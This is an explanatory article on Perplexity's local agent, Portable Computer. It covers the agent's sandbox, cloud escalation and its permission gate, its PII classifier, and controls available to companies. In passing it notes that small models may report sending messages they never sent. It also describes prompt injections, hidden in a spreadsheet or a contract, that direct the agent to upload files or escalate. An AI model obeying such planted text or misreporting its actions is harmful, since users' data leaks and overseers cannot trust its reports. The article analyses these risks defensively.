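Removing a skill from the record can also slow the agent down. The inference engine can reuse its cache from the previous step only up to the first change in the prompt, so if the harness removes a skill from the middle of the record, the engine has to process everything after it again. On a DGX Spark, that can take many seconds when the record is long.

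### Connectors as command-line tools

Connectors would otherwise be among the largest items in the prompt. According to HotHardware, Perplexity's "app connectors" are what others call MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for linking models to outside services. An MCP server supplies a list of its tools, describing each one and the inputs it accepts, and harnesses commonly put the whole list in the prompt. Four services with 30 tools each, at 300 tokens per tool, would take up 36,000 tokens, even if the agent only needs to post one message.

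Nuñez reports that Perplexity converted popular connectors such as Gmail and GitHub from MCP servers into compact command-line tools, which the agent runs by typing a command. HotHardware's comparison is therefore right about what these connectors do but not about how they work. The prompt needs little more than the name of each program. To attach a file or search by date, the model can look up just that part of the program's help text.

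The drawback is an extra step whenever the model needs to look something up. A command is also easier to get wrong than a call to an MCP tool. An MCP tool has named, typed inputs, so the software can reject a call with a missing channel name before running it. A command is a line of text in which a misplaced quotation mark can change the meaning, and Slack messages often contain quotation marks. A well-made program will catch many of these errors, and models are trained on many shell commands, so the tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a small model. Compact tools may also leave out rarely used functions of the original service.

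### Summaries of old context

Even with a short prompt, a long task will eventually reach the limit. The harness then summarises the long prompt to bring it below 100,000 tokens, which Perplexity calls context compaction, and the task continues from the summary. Without this, the agent would have to stop or keep working in the range where Qwen becomes unreliable.

Compaction can lose more information than any of the other measures. A summary of the founder's task might keep the conclusion that users drop out at the second screen but omit that the count excluded test accounts. The agent can reread the original file, which is still on the disk, but only if it notices that something is missing. A mistake in the summary is worse than an omission, because the agent will treat it as fact from then on.

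Compaction also takes time. A DGX Spark generates 12 to 48 tokens per second, so a 2,000-token summary would take between 42 seconds and almost three minutes to write. The slower end is more likely because the model is working from a very long text. In November, Perplexity began to summarise long Computer conversations in the background, which it says cut the pauses by 94% and the credits used per turn by 7%. The mention of credits suggests these figures come from the cloud version. A local agent would gain less from the same change because the background summary would compete with the main task for one graphics chip.

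### Checks on the work

The last addition is what Nuñez calls self-verification hooks, which monitor the health of a task. A hook is code that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as after each tool call or just before the agent reports that it has finished. It could detect that the agent has tried the same failing command five times, or that it is about to report sending a Slack message that it never sent. Small models are prone to both faults, and catching them early avoids the wasted steps that would have followed.

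Deutscher describes the feature differently, as a mechanism that verifies the accuracy of responses, which is much harder. In the founder's task, every command could succeed and the message could reach the right channel, but the agent could still identify the wrong screen as the reason for the lost users. If the harness asks the same model to review its own answer, the model may well repeat its mistake, and each review uses more time and tokens. Neither account lists the checks. In Nvidia's example of a tax task, the agent cites the exact file and page for every figure, which may be a more dependable safeguard because the user can look them up.

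Together, the measures seem to save tokens. TechSpot reports that Perplexity's harness used the fewest tokens on all three of the company's benchmarks, by Perplexity's own count. Those totals can't show how much each measure contributed.

### The sandbox

Open-source harnesses give an agent full permissions by default. If the agent can run shell commands, those permissions let it read the user's private keys, delete family photographs, or send either to a stranger.

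Portable Computer's sandbox relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. A sandbox gives the kernel rules about which requests to allow, and the kernel blocks the rest. Deutscher reports that Perplexity's sandbox keeps the models away from parts of the system irrelevant to their work, and that the software also blocks unauthorised network connections.

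The network rules still apply if the model follows a malicious instruction. Suppose someone signs up for the founder's product and enters, as a company name, an instruction to upload the whole spreadsheet to a certain website. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in material an agent will read, and a small model may follow it. The network rules would block the upload anyway. A line in the system prompt telling the model to ignore such instructions would give much weaker protection, because it would depend on the model following that line.

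The harness won't run without the sandbox, a design engineers call failing closed. If a user's system can't start the sandbox, perhaps because of an employer's security settings, the user can't use the agent at all. This is inconvenient, but otherwise the agent would run unprotected, without warning, on machines where something is already wrong.

A sandbox can't prevent mistakes that its rules permit. If the agent can write to the folder that holds the spreadsheet, it can also overwrite the spreadsheet. HotHardware says that shell commands run "with human supervision", which might catch such a mistake, but it doesn't explain whether the user approves each command or merely watches. It would be hard for the agent to work through the night if the user had to approve every command. Caswell, who wrote the Tom's Guide article, reasonably wanted more detail about exactly what the agent can access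 and how the permissions work, since the value of a sandbox depends almost entirely on its rules.

Users of other agent harnesses can add their own sandbox, such as Nvidia's open-source OpenShell, which wraps around an existing agent. Nvidia demonstrates it with a coding agent called Pi. The user writes a policy file that sets what the agent can read on the disk, which network addresses it can reach and what privileges it has. This takes more effort than installing Portable Computer, but the user can read the rules. Perplexity's main advantage is therefore that its sandbox is always on, even for people who would never write a policy file.

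### What a connector sends out

The task used no cloud model, but it still sent the founder's findings to Slack's servers. A tally of zero credits therefore shows only that no cloud model was used, not that all the data stayed on the device.

When a connector fetches information, it also sends some out. For example, the agent has to send Google a search query to find last night's bug reports in Gmail. In its release notes, Perplexity suggests having the agent compare those reports with new GitHub issues and then draft a Slack update. This task involves three outside companies before anyone sees the draft.

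Deutscher reports that Portable Computer asks for the user's permission before it sends data to external tools, and that it doesn't give those tools access to files on the device. Slack receives the message but can't open the spreadsheet. Most other accounts mention permission only for sending content to the cloud or to a cloud model, so her article is the clearest evidence that connectors need it too. She doesn't say whether the app asks before every message or once for each connector. If it asks only once, a founder who approved Slack last month might not notice that the "top insights" include a list of customers' names until the message appears in the channel.

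The sandbox is of limited help here because its network rules have to let the connector reach Slack, and a rule based only on Slack's address also allows traffic to workspaces other than the founder's. Perplexity may have fixed this by keeping the connectors separate from the agent's other tools, but the coverage doesn't include that detail.

### Working without a network

A user who turns off the network loses the connectors, web search and any help from cloud models. The remaining parts are all on the device, so the agent should still be able to read local files and write a report.

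However, nobody seems to have published a test with the network disconnected. The paid subscription is an obstacle to offline use. Quijano writes that users need one even if they run everything locally, so the app must confirm it at some point, but he doesn't say whether it does so once, every month or every time it starts. The first installation also needs a connection, because the app has to download the model.

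Perplexity's use of the word "offline" doesn't establish whether Portable Computer works without an internet connection. In its November release notes, Perplexity lists "Work offline" among the uses of the fully local mode on the Mac, a different version of the product. But it explains this as running tasks "without sending them to cloud orchestration", which a computer could do while connected to the internet. ZimaSpace calls Portable Computer "local-first, not necessarily offline-only", which describes its option to use the cloud but doesn't explain what happens without a connection. Portable Computer will probably keep working on a plane if the user has signed in beforehand. Because it requires a subscription, it's doubtful that it would work at all on a machine that must never connect to the internet, such as one in a secure laboratory.

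## How a step is sent to a cloud model and what the user approves

When a step is too hard for a 27-billion-parameter model and the machine is online, the agent can send that one step to a frontier model, which is called cloud escalation. Each escalation must first pass a permission gate, which checks the outgoing text and then prompts the user for approval.

The fullest description of the process comes from an article by the AI news site MarkTechPost, which gmagazine reposted. With escalation switched on, the sequence is as follows:

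1. The local model reaches a step that needs live web data or stronger reasoning, and the orchestrator pauses the task.
2. The harness selects the context that the step needs.
3. A classifier on the device scans that text for personal information.
4. The app shows the user exactly what would leave the machine.
5. The user approves or refuses.
6. If the user approves, the orchestrator sends the text to one of more than 15 cloud models, which returns written advice.

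The cloud model gets no direct access to the user's files, tools or conversation with the agent. Its answer returns to the local workflow, according to Tom's Guide, and the local model has to act on it. This limits the information the cloud model receives, but also how much it can help. If the harness leaves out an important clause of a contract, the cloud model can't open the file to look for it.

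Live web data is an odd reason to escalate, since the agent already has a web search tool. Simple searches may not need escalation. In that case, the search query leaves the machine by another route, and any client's name in it reaches a search service. It is unclear whether the classifier also scans search queries.

The gate depends on the local model to detect that it needs help and on the classifier to detect the personal information, and either model can make a mistake.

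### Deciding that help is needed

The system selects steps to send to the cloud as it works. The user can approve or refuse them but doesn't write rules about which steps may be sent. Deutscher writes in SiliconANGLE that the system does this when the on-device model struggles to complete a task.

If the local model misreads a contract but is confident in its reading, it won't escalate the step to a cloud model. The user will then get a wrong answer without ever seeing a prompt, though privacy isn't affected. If the model escalates a step it could have done locally, it uses credits and sends out text for no benefit. Perplexity reports that escalation raised the agent's score on a test of command-line tasks, so the model seems to escalate at useful moments at least some of the time.

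An attacker might also try to trigger an escalation, for example by hiding a prompt injection in a contract to tell the agent that the document is too difficult and that it should get a second opinion on the full text. The gate offers some protection because the user would see the whole contract in the prompt and could wonder why it was there.

### A question about a contract

Suppose a consultant asks the agent whether a client can leave a supply contract early. The agent finds the contract on the disk and reads it locally, but can't work out how one of the clauses applies. It proposes to send this invented text to a cloud model:

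> Maria Keller of Brightwater Foods wants to end a supply contract on 3 March, 60 days early. Clause 9 caps damages at £400,000 except for wilful breach. She wants to leave because Brightwater is about to buy a competing supplier. Does the cap apply?

A classifier like the one Perplexity has published should flag "Maria Keller" as a person and "3 March" as a date. It has nine categories: people, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, web links, dates, account numbers, secrets such as passwords, and other personal information. None covers companies, so it may well not flag "Brightwater Foods".

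The most damaging part of the text is the planned purchase. It is a confidential fact about a business and names no person, so a detector of personal information isn't designed to flag it. Only the user can catch it, by reading the text before approving it. The adviser doesn't need this fact, because a question about "a customer" who wants to leave "for commercial reasons" would get much the same answer.

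It is unclear whether Portable Computer lets the user edit the text, or whether it masks flagged details automatically. Perplexity's model can mask them. In the example on the model page, it replaces a name, an email address and a phone number with category labels and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. In the contract question, it would hide Keller's name but leave her company and its plans visible.

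Masking everything can also make a question impossible to answer. *PII-Bench* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether a candidate is suitable for a senior research post. If the software masks the candidate's education and work history, the model can't judge. The paper proposes masking only the personal details that the question doesn't need. In the contract example, the software could mask Keller's name without affecting the answer. But if the text gave two dates instead of "60 days early" and the software masked them, the adviser couldn't work out how early she was leaving.

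If the consultant approves, the adviser might reply that the cap may not protect a client who leaves deliberately, depending on how the contract defines "wilful". The local model can then search the contract for a definition.

### What one approval covers

Each approval covers one transfer, so the first approval doesn't allow the agent to send the rest of the contract. If the local model finds the definition of "wilful" but can't interpret it, the agent needs a new approval, and the consultant sees another prompt with the new text.

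This protects the user from a single careless click, but it also means the user judges each piece of text separately. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2026) describes how details in chatbot conversations that are harmless one at a time can add up over several messages until they identify someone. Detectors that check each message in isolation can't track this build-up.

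The same could happen over a long task in Portable Computer. One request might mention a family-owned food company in Leeds, the next its 80 employees, and a third its owner's recent appointment as a magistrate. A user might reasonably approve each request, but together they could identify one person. Because the adviser never receives the conversation, each request also has to include background, which creates more chances for such details to be sent. A user who wants to prevent this has to remember what earlier requests contained.

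### After a refusal

The launch coverage doesn't specify what Portable Computer does when the user refuses to send a step to a cloud model. The task could continue, because the files, the record and the orchestrator are all on the device. The local model could attempt the step itself, skip it, or stop and report that it couldn't finish.

Perplexity's Mac software suggests that the first is most likely. On 1 September, a week after Portable Computer came out, the company introduced a similar check, the Privacy Gate, as part of Hybrid Compute, which splits a task between the cloud and a Mac. According to *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026), when the gate flags something, the user chooses whether that part of the task runs locally or goes to the cloud. Android Authority describes the same choice, including the option to upload everything anyway.

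If Portable Computer works in the same way, the consultant who refuses to send a step to the cloud will get an answer from the local model that had just flagged the step as too hard for it. That answer will need more checking than usual. Refusing is an even bigger problem when the step needs current information, such as last week's exchange rate, because the local model can't produce that information by reasoning.

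Accounts also differ on whether the classifier can stop a transfer by itself. Zeeb (2026), in *Official Perplexity Computer Breakdown (2026)*, a post on the AI company Vellum's blog, writes that flagged content is blocked from upload. According to the gmagazine article, the user decides whether to upload it. The gmagazine account is more likely to be correct, since Zeeb relied partly on MarkTechPost's coverage and the Mac software also leaves the choice to the user.

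### Which classifier Portable Computer uses

Perplexity later released details of PII-Tracer, a detector for personally identifiable information (PII). It reportedly has 0.6 billion parameters and 37 labels and uses constrained Viterbi decoding. Perplexity tested it on PII-TRACE, a benchmark reported to contain 13,148 synthetic conversations. The model page that fits this description, for Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking*, lists the same size, number of labels and decoding method but doesn't use the name PII-Tracer.

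No source confirms that Portable Computer shipped with this model, but there is good circumstantial evidence that it did. A second page offers a version of Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* repackaged for vLLM, and the software needed to run it. That software comes from the "dgx-spark/pii" folder of Perplexity's code, and the developers tested it on a DGX Spark, the machine Portable Computer first ran on. The underlying model dates from 8 June 2026, eleven weeks before the launch.

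The model is linked to the Mac in a similar way. Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac and iPhone engineering, said of the Privacy Gate that "we built and trained our own PII classifier". The company has also published *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, a compressed version of this model for Apple's chips, and recommends it for use on the device. Both products most likely use this model or a closely related one, though Perplexity may have replaced the June version before either launch.

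### How the classifier labels text

The classifier is built on a small Qwen model, but it labels text instead of generating it. As in the design OpenAI describes for its Privacy Filter, the model labels the whole input in one pass, and a second stage joins the labels into spans of text. This is much quicker than asking a chatbot to list the names in a document.

The model reads in both directions, so its label for a word can depend on the words after it as well as the words before it. This helps with a word like "Jordan", which is probably a person if the next word is "signed" and a country if the next words are "exports phosphate".

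For each token, the model produces 1,024 numbers that represent the token in its context. A final layer turns these into 37 scores, one for each possible label. Each of the nine categories has four labels, which mark the beginning, inside or end of a span, or a single-token span. The remaining label marks tokens outside any span.

The simplest way to finish would be to give each token its highest-scoring label, but this can produce nonsense, such as a name that begins and never ends. Constrained Viterbi decoding instead finds the sequence of labels with the highest total score among those that make sense:

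total score = Σ s(token, label) + Σ b(previous label, label)

Here s is the model's score for giving a token a label, and b is an adjustment for moving from one label to the next. For forbidden moves, such as from the beginning of a name to the inside of an email address, b is minus infinity, which rules out any sequence that contains one.

In this invented example, "Maria" and "Keller" are one token each, and b is zero for permitted moves. "Maria" scores 5.0 as the beginning of a name and 4.8 as a complete name. "Keller" scores 3.1 as outside any span and 3.0 as the end of a name. Taking the best label for each token gives a beginning followed by an outside, which isn't allowed. The two sensible options are "Maria" alone, which totals 7.9, and "Maria Keller", which totals 8.0. The decoder chooses "Maria Keller" and so flags the surname, which labeling each token separately would have missed.

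The model handles at most 4,096 tokens at once. If a program sends it a longer text, the vLLM version silently drops the rest and reports success, so a name on the last page of a long contract would go unchecked. Perplexity's client program avoids this by splitting the text into pieces of 4,096 tokens that overlap by 512, so a name cut off at the end of one piece appears whole in the next.

The classifier takes up 1.8 gigabytes of memory, which a DGX Spark can easily spare. A 24-gigabyte card has only about 7 gigabytes left after loading Qwen, and the classifier would take up space that could otherwise hold the cache for about 27,000 tokens of the agent's work.

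### How much the classifier misses

The most important figure for privacy is recall, the share of the personal information in a text that the classifier finds. According to Perplexity figures quoted by Gear Live (2026), recall is about 0.97 on short passages but only about 0.69 on documents of more than 10,000 characters. Ten thousand characters is roughly 2,500 tokens, so the model's input limit of 4,096 tokens can explain the drop only for much longer documents.

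If recall counts whole identifiers and each miss is independent, the classifier would find all ten identifiers about 74% of the time in a short text and about 2% in a long document.

Most escalations should be closer to the short case, since the harness sends only the context a step needs. The contract question above, for example, is about 250 characters long. The danger is greatest when an escalation includes many pages, because the classifier misses the most and the user is least likely to read everything.

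The page for the Mac version lists weaker results. On a benchmark of 13,479 documents, the June model found 74.8% of the characters in personal information. The document count differs from the one reported for PII-TRACE, so this may be an earlier version of that benchmark or a different test. The model's precision, the share of flagged characters that were personal, was 41%. In a text with 1,000 characters of personal information, the model would find 748, miss 252 and wrongly flag about 1,080 others. Users who see more false warnings than true ones may soon start ignoring the warnings.

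The same model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95% on a dataset called ai4privacy, compared with 53% on the first benchmark. Its performance evidently depends heavily on the kind of text, and neither result comes from requests that Portable Computer sends.

Requiring higher confidence before the model flags text would remove some false warnings, but it could also let secrets through. In one of Perplexity's checks, the model wrongly marked the letters "SSN" (short for Social Security number) as an account number, with a confidence of about 0.43. In another, it correctly flagged a password with a confidence of 0.429, while names, email addresses and phone numbers in the same check all scored above 0.96. A threshold high enough to remove the false "SSN" warning would also let the password through.

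*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) found that language models regularly overlook people's names, even in short texts, when the context is ambiguous. For example, the name of a client called Will Price would be hard to recognise in "Will Price accept the new terms?" The study looked at large language models used as privacy tools. Perplexity's classifier works differently, but it has to resolve the same ambiguity.

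Even perfect recall wouldn't guarantee anonymity. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAT-Bench* that developers have usually tested such tools on whether they remove particular identifiers, which doesn't show whether someone could still work out who the person is. "The only dentist on the island" contains no name, address or number, but identifies the dentist to anyone who knows the island.

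Perplexity's model has a feature that might in principle help with this, and with confidential facts such as Brightwater's planned purchase. Besides labelling tokens, the model scores the sensitivity of the whole text, based on the average of all its token representations. The score is of little use at present, because texts full of personal information got only about 0.02 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity advises developers to calibrate the score before using it to block anything.

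*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), which presents a similar detector, recommends using it as one part of a larger privacy system because it can miss identifiers. Portable Computer fits that advice better than the Mac software seems to. The Mac software's Privacy Gate asks the user what to do when it flags something, so an account number it misses may go to the cloud without the user being asked. Portable Computer asks before every escalation, even when the classifier finds nothing, so the user has a chance to notice the number.

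## Whether a permission prompt gives companies enough control

A prompt before every escalation leaves the decision to the user. That suits people working on their own files, but an employee's company may already have made the decision, for instance by promising a client never to send its documents to an outside AI provider. In August 2026, Computerworld reported that two consultants thought Portable Computer gave companies too little say in such cases.

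Aman Mahapatra of Tribeca Softtech objected that users can consent to a transfer, but administrators have no deterministic way to forbid one. A deterministic control gives the same result every time, regardless of who is using the computer or how a model interprets the text. Justin Greis of Acceligence said that a company must be able to stop the agent from asking at all.

Greis's demand goes slightly further. A company could satisfy Mahapatra by blocking the transfer after the prompt appears. But if the software came from their employer, employees who saw the prompt might reasonably assume that their employer was happy for them to say yes.

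Beejoli Shah, replying for Perplexity, said that text inside a document cannot authorise an escalation, that escalation is off until someone enables it, and that each approval covers only one action.

### What the reply answers

Shah's point about documents concerns prompt injection. If the model could grant approval itself, an instruction hidden in a file might cause it to do so. No wording in a document can grant approval if only a click in the app can. If the software works as Shah describes, this protection is deterministic in Mahapatra's sense.

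A hidden instruction could still trigger a request, and the user would then have to notice that something was wrong.

The requirement to enable escalation is harder to judge because its value depends on who controls the setting. If administrators can turn escalation off and lock the setting, employees never see a prompt and Greis gets what he asked for. If employees control it, the same person enables escalation and then approves the prompt. Perplexity's *Enterprise Security Hub Settings*, a help page for administrators, covers sharing, file downloads and data retention but has no setting for escalation.

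If each approval covers only one action, a careless click can do less damage, but people see more prompts and may read each one less carefully.

None of this stops an employee, even an honest one, from approving something the company forbids. A new employee may not know what the company promised a particular client, and someone with a deadline in an hour may decide that three paragraphs can't do much harm.

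### How people treat repeated prompts

The most relevant recent figures come from coding agents, which ask for permission often. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic took this as a sign of fatigue, but most requests in ordinary use were probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. To measure carelessness, researchers would have to plant requests that users should refuse and count how many they approved.

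Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped checking each action in advance and started watching for trouble instead. This can work well for code, since a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but it works badly for confidential text, which nobody can take back once it has reached another company's server.

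If each approval really covers only one action, users of Portable Computer can't drift into automatic approval in quite the same way, but they can still approve actions without reading the prompts.

Research on web browsers suggests that people heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about faulty security certificates, which often appear on harmless sites, but only about a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. Portable Computer's prompt is probably closer to the certificate warning, because it appears before every escalation and most escalations will be harmless. The classifier's flags could make dangerous escalations stand out, but only if false alarms are rare. False alarms were common in Perplexity's own tests of a similar classifier.

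Even attentive employees won't catch everything. Suppose a company's employees see 100 prompts a week, two of which contain text the company forbids anyone to send, and they refuse nine out of every ten such prompts. Over 50 working weeks, the company will send out forbidden text ten times. Many companies could accept that for ordinary business documents, but a company that has promised a client it will never happen could not.

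### A law firm's client file

Suppose a law firm is defending a manufacturer accused of price-fixing, and its contract with the client bans sending the client's documents to outside AI providers. An associate asks Portable Computer, running on a DGX Spark in the office, to build a timeline from 400 of the client's emails. The local model can't tell whether one message to a competitor amounts to an agreement on prices, so it proposes sending that message and the two before it to a cloud model.

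The firm might rely on any of four controls:

| Control | Who decides | Can it stop an associate who would approve? | Available for Portable Computer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt | The associate | No | Yes, before every escalation |
| Administrator policy | The firm, in advance | Yes, if it bans escalation outright | No clear documentation |
| Network block | The firm, in advance | Yes, while the machine stays behind the block | Yes, but the app may not work fully |
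| Audit log | The firm, afterwards | No | No documented record of escalations |

If the prompt is the only control, the outcome depends on whether the associate remembers the terms the firm agreed to with the client. The app shows the three emails but not those terms. An associate who remembers them will refuse, but one who doesn't may check the emails for names, find only initials, and approve.

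Perplexity used a similar case to promote Hybrid Compute on the Mac. In a demonstration that Nuñez describes, a lawyer updated a draft brief using privileged case files on a Mac while an agent in the cloud collected public case law. Perplexity said only anonymised legal questions left the Mac. The demonstration showed that a lawyer can work this way when the system divides the task correctly, but it didn't test what happens when the lawyer approves sharing something that should have stayed on the Mac.

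If the associate approves, the firm's contract with Perplexity may limit the harm. Perplexity's Jon Staff told the Hybrid Compute briefing that enterprise contracts can include zero-data-retention terms, under which a provider doesn't keep what it receives. Administrators can also turn on incognito mode for all users. Perplexity says this mode keeps conversations and attachments for only 24 hours, but it is unclear whether it covers escalations from Portable Computer. Neither measure would satisfy this client, whose contract bans sending the documents at all.

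### An administrator policy

A simple policy would turn off escalation for everyone working on the client's case. The permission prompt would never appear, and the local model would try to interpret the three emails or report that it couldn't. The associate might get a worse timeline, but the firm would keep its promise.

A policy can also make the agent more convenient. In another Hybrid Compute demonstration, an agent worked on a private equity deal for about 40 minutes with no human input. A local task that stops to ask permission can't run unattended like this, and if it reaches a hard step at midnight, it may wait until morning for an answer. If the firm has already banned escalation, the agent can carry on without asking.

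Other companies already offer controls of this kind for their agents. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* distinguishes "defaults", which members can change, from "requirements", which set limits they cannot relax. Administrators can still get such rules wrong. OpenAI's system reads policies from top to bottom, and if a policy marked to stop after a match applies, the system skips everything below it, including the baseline for the whole workspace. If a law firm put a permissive policy of this type for its research staff above a strict one for the price-fixing case, researchers working on the case could be exempt from the strict policy.

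Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes an agent whose permission system enforces the organisation's network settings on each member's device. Unlike Portable Computer, Claude Cowork uses cloud models for all its reasoning, so an administrator can restrict which folders and outside addresses the agent uses but can't keep the text it works on away from Anthropic's models. Portable Computer could keep a whole task on the device, so a ban on escalation to cloud models would be more useful there.

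Perplexity also has some experience of building such controls. Administrators can stop the assistant in Comet, its web browser, from taking actions for anyone in their organisation and can limit its access to particular websites, according to Morales's *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*. Morales's *Computer for Enterprise* lists more controls for the cloud version of Computer, where administrators can disable the agent for everyone or for particular members, switch off individual connectors and restrict which models it uses.

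That help page predates Portable Computer and describes tasks that run in Perplexity's cloud. If the same settings apply to the local app, a firm could disable the Slack and Gmail connectors, through which client material could also leave the firm. It might also be able to block escalation by disabling every cloud model, if Perplexity allows that. Turning Computer off would keep the emails away from the cloud model, but the firm would also lose the agent.

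Credit limits are a less direct method. Morales writes that administrators can cap the credits for each type of seat and change the allowance for individual users. Since escalations use credits and local work doesn't, an allowance of zero might leave the associate with a purely local agent. It's unclear from the page whether administrators can set an allowance to zero, or what Portable Computer does when the credits run out. Even if this worked, a billing control would be a poor way to enforce confidentiality, because someone in accounts could raise the limit without knowing why it was there.

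Hybrid Compute came closer to what the consultants wanted. Nuñez reported on 1 September that administrators can set one sensitivity policy for the whole organisation and check a full record of what leaves each device. Both features were for Hybrid Compute on Macs, which companies had to opt into. As of early December 2026, there is no clear evidence that Perplexity has added either to Portable Computer. Perplexity sells both products to enterprise customers and could have added them without much publicity, so a company considering Portable Computer should ask for a demonstration of both features.

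The sensitivity policy might not fully satisfy Mahapatra even if Portable Computer had it. If the policy acts only on what Hybrid Compute's classifier flags, it could miss the three emails, which might contain no full names or account numbers. They are sensitive because of the case they belong to, which the firm knows from the folder they are in. A rule that nothing from that folder may leave the machine would be deterministic, while a rule against sending "sensitive" text would depend on a model's judgement. Nuñez doesn't explain which kind of rule Perplexity's policy supports. Either way, a single policy for the whole organisation might not suit a firm whose clients have different terms.

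### A network block

The firm can also block connections to Perplexity's servers on its network, so the emails won't reach those servers even if the associate approves the prompt. This control doesn't depend on a classifier or on Perplexity having built the right setting. The block is safer on the firm's own network equipment than on the DGX Spark, where an associate with administrator rights could change it. Even then, the machine is small enough to take home and connect to a network without the block.

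For the strictest clients, the firm could keep the machine off the internet permanently, which the hardware allows. Nvidia's *Delivering Lifecycle Control for AI Infrastructure at Scale* explains how IT departments can run groups of DGX Sparks offline. They install the software from a USB drive or a local server and can supply updates from an on-site copy of the software archive.

A full network block might disrupt Portable Computer, since the app requires a subscription and may need to confirm it online. A partial block could let the app check the subscription while stopping escalations, but only if the two kinds of traffic go to different addresses. Perplexity could help by publishing a list of the addresses the app uses and what each is for.

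The firm would also lose web search and the connectors. A partial block could permit Slack, but the agent could then send the emails to Slack. The associate might get frustrated, copy the three emails to a phone and paste them into a chatbot, leaving the firm with no permission prompt and no record.

### An audit log

With an audit log, the firm could see what was sent and when, though the log doesn't stop the associate from sending it. The firm could then warn the client, ask Perplexity to delete the text and find out whether other associates had made the same mistake. Employees who know about the log may also read permission prompts more carefully.

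Perplexity's existing log is available to organisations with at least 50 seats or at least one Enterprise Max user, so a small law firm would need to buy the more expensive Max plan for at least one person. An administrator has to switch the log on and give Perplexity a web address. Perplexity then sends each entry to that address as the event happens. According to Perplexity's *Audit Logs*, an entry includes the time, the user's email address, the IP address and the type of event.

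The listed types include logins, questions, answers, file uploads and downloads, settings changes, and agent actions in Comet. None is specific to Portable Computer or to a user approving or refusing an escalation. An escalation might appear under a general type such as a question, but nothing on the page confirms this. Morales writes that the log captures all Computer activity, including the use of connectors and credits. The list has no separate entry for those either, so it may be incomplete.

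If Portable Computer's credit use does appear in the log, a charge during work on the price-fixing case would show the firm that the agent had probably used a cloud model. The firm would still need to find out which emails the agent had sent to that model.

Nobody could answer that question from a log unless it contained the text, or at least identified the files it came from. Perplexity records the full wording of ordinary questions and answers, so a similar entry for an escalation would put the client's emails in the log. The firm would then have to restrict access to the log as strictly as access to the case. If it sent the entries to Slack, which Perplexity supports, it would create another copy of the emails on an outside server. That copy might also be incomplete. The Slack version cuts each detail to 500 characters, so three emails totalling 2,000 characters would lose three quarters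 of their text.

A record kept on the firm's own systems would suit a local agent better. Nvidia's management tools already let IT staff collect reports from each DGX Spark without installing extra software on it, and Nvidia recommends keeping evidence about disk encryption for at least 180 to 365 days. But these reports cover things like disk, driver and network health. They would show that the associate's machine was working properly on the day the emails left, not what the agent did.

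## What the published tests show

A company that bans escalation must rely on the local model alone. Most of the evidence about what that model can do comes from Perplexity, which published scores on four benchmarks when it launched Portable Computer. Perplexity used three of them to compare its harness with Pi, the coding agent that Nvidia uses to demonstrate OpenShell, and with Hermes, an open-source general-purpose agent. It used the fourth to compare the local model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the cloud.

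TechSpot reports these accuracy scores for the three harnesses:

| Benchmark | Portable Computer | Pi | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Knowledge Work Bench | 82.6% | 77.6% | 74.0% |
| BrowseComp | 66.7% | 50.2% | 43.9% |
| ParseBench-100 | 65.1% | 13.9% | 34.6% |

In the first row, all three harnesses ran Qwen 3.8 27B. TechSpot doesn't name the model for the other two rows. It calls Portable Computer the fastest on those two benchmarks, but its figures measure accuracy, not time.

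### The office-work benchmark

Perplexity tested Portable Computer on a DGX Spark using its own Local Knowledge Work Bench, a set of 53 tasks in deep research, financial analysis and document creation. Portable Computer scored 82.6% with plain Qwen and 85.4% with PPLX 27B.

These percentages can't come from a single pass-or-fail run, because completing 43 of 53 tasks gives 81.1%, completing 44 gives 83.0%, and no score in between is possible. Averaging several runs would give finer steps, but no number of pass-or-fail runs from two to ten produces all four of the benchmark's scores. Perplexity therefore probably gave partial credit, so that a report with four of its five required findings might score 80%.

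Because the test gives partial credit, 85.4% could mean that the agent finished most tasks perfectly and failed the rest, or that it left a flaw in nearly every one. An average score with partial credit can be much higher than the share of tasks fully passed. Qwen reports that its 27B model fully passed 20.4% of the tasks on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam but earned an average score of 42.9%. Someone who needs a finished financial analysis would care more about the share of tasks fully passed.

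The small number of tasks is a bigger problem. A different set of 53 tasks would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates by how much. For a pass-or-fail test it is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.826 × 0.174 ÷ 53) ≈ 0.052,

or about 5 percentage points, where p is the score and n the number of tasks. Partial credit makes the error smaller, because scores between 0 and 1 vary most when every one of them is either 0 or 1. Even so, Portable Computer's lead over Pi is only 5.0 points. Pi's score has an error of its own, and if the two were independent, the error on the difference would be up to 7.7 points.

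Both harnesses attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard task would lower both scores. This makes the comparison more reliable, but perhaps not enough to show which harness is better. If tasks are counted as pass or fail, Perplexity's five-point lead over Pi equals fewer than three tasks. At best for Perplexity, its agent completed three tasks that Pi failed, and the two agreed on all the others. Even this wouldn't be strong evidence of a better harness, since a fair coin lands heads three times in a row one time in eight. The lead over Hermes, equal to four or five tasks, is somewhat stronger evidence. PPLX 27B's gain over plain Qwen equals one and a half tasks and could easily be luck.

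The evidence would be much stronger if Portable Computer did slightly better than Pi on nearly every task, but only the score for each task could show whether it did. Nuñez describes the benchmark as internal, and as of early December 2026 Perplexity does not appear to have released the tasks, the grading rules or the agents' answers.

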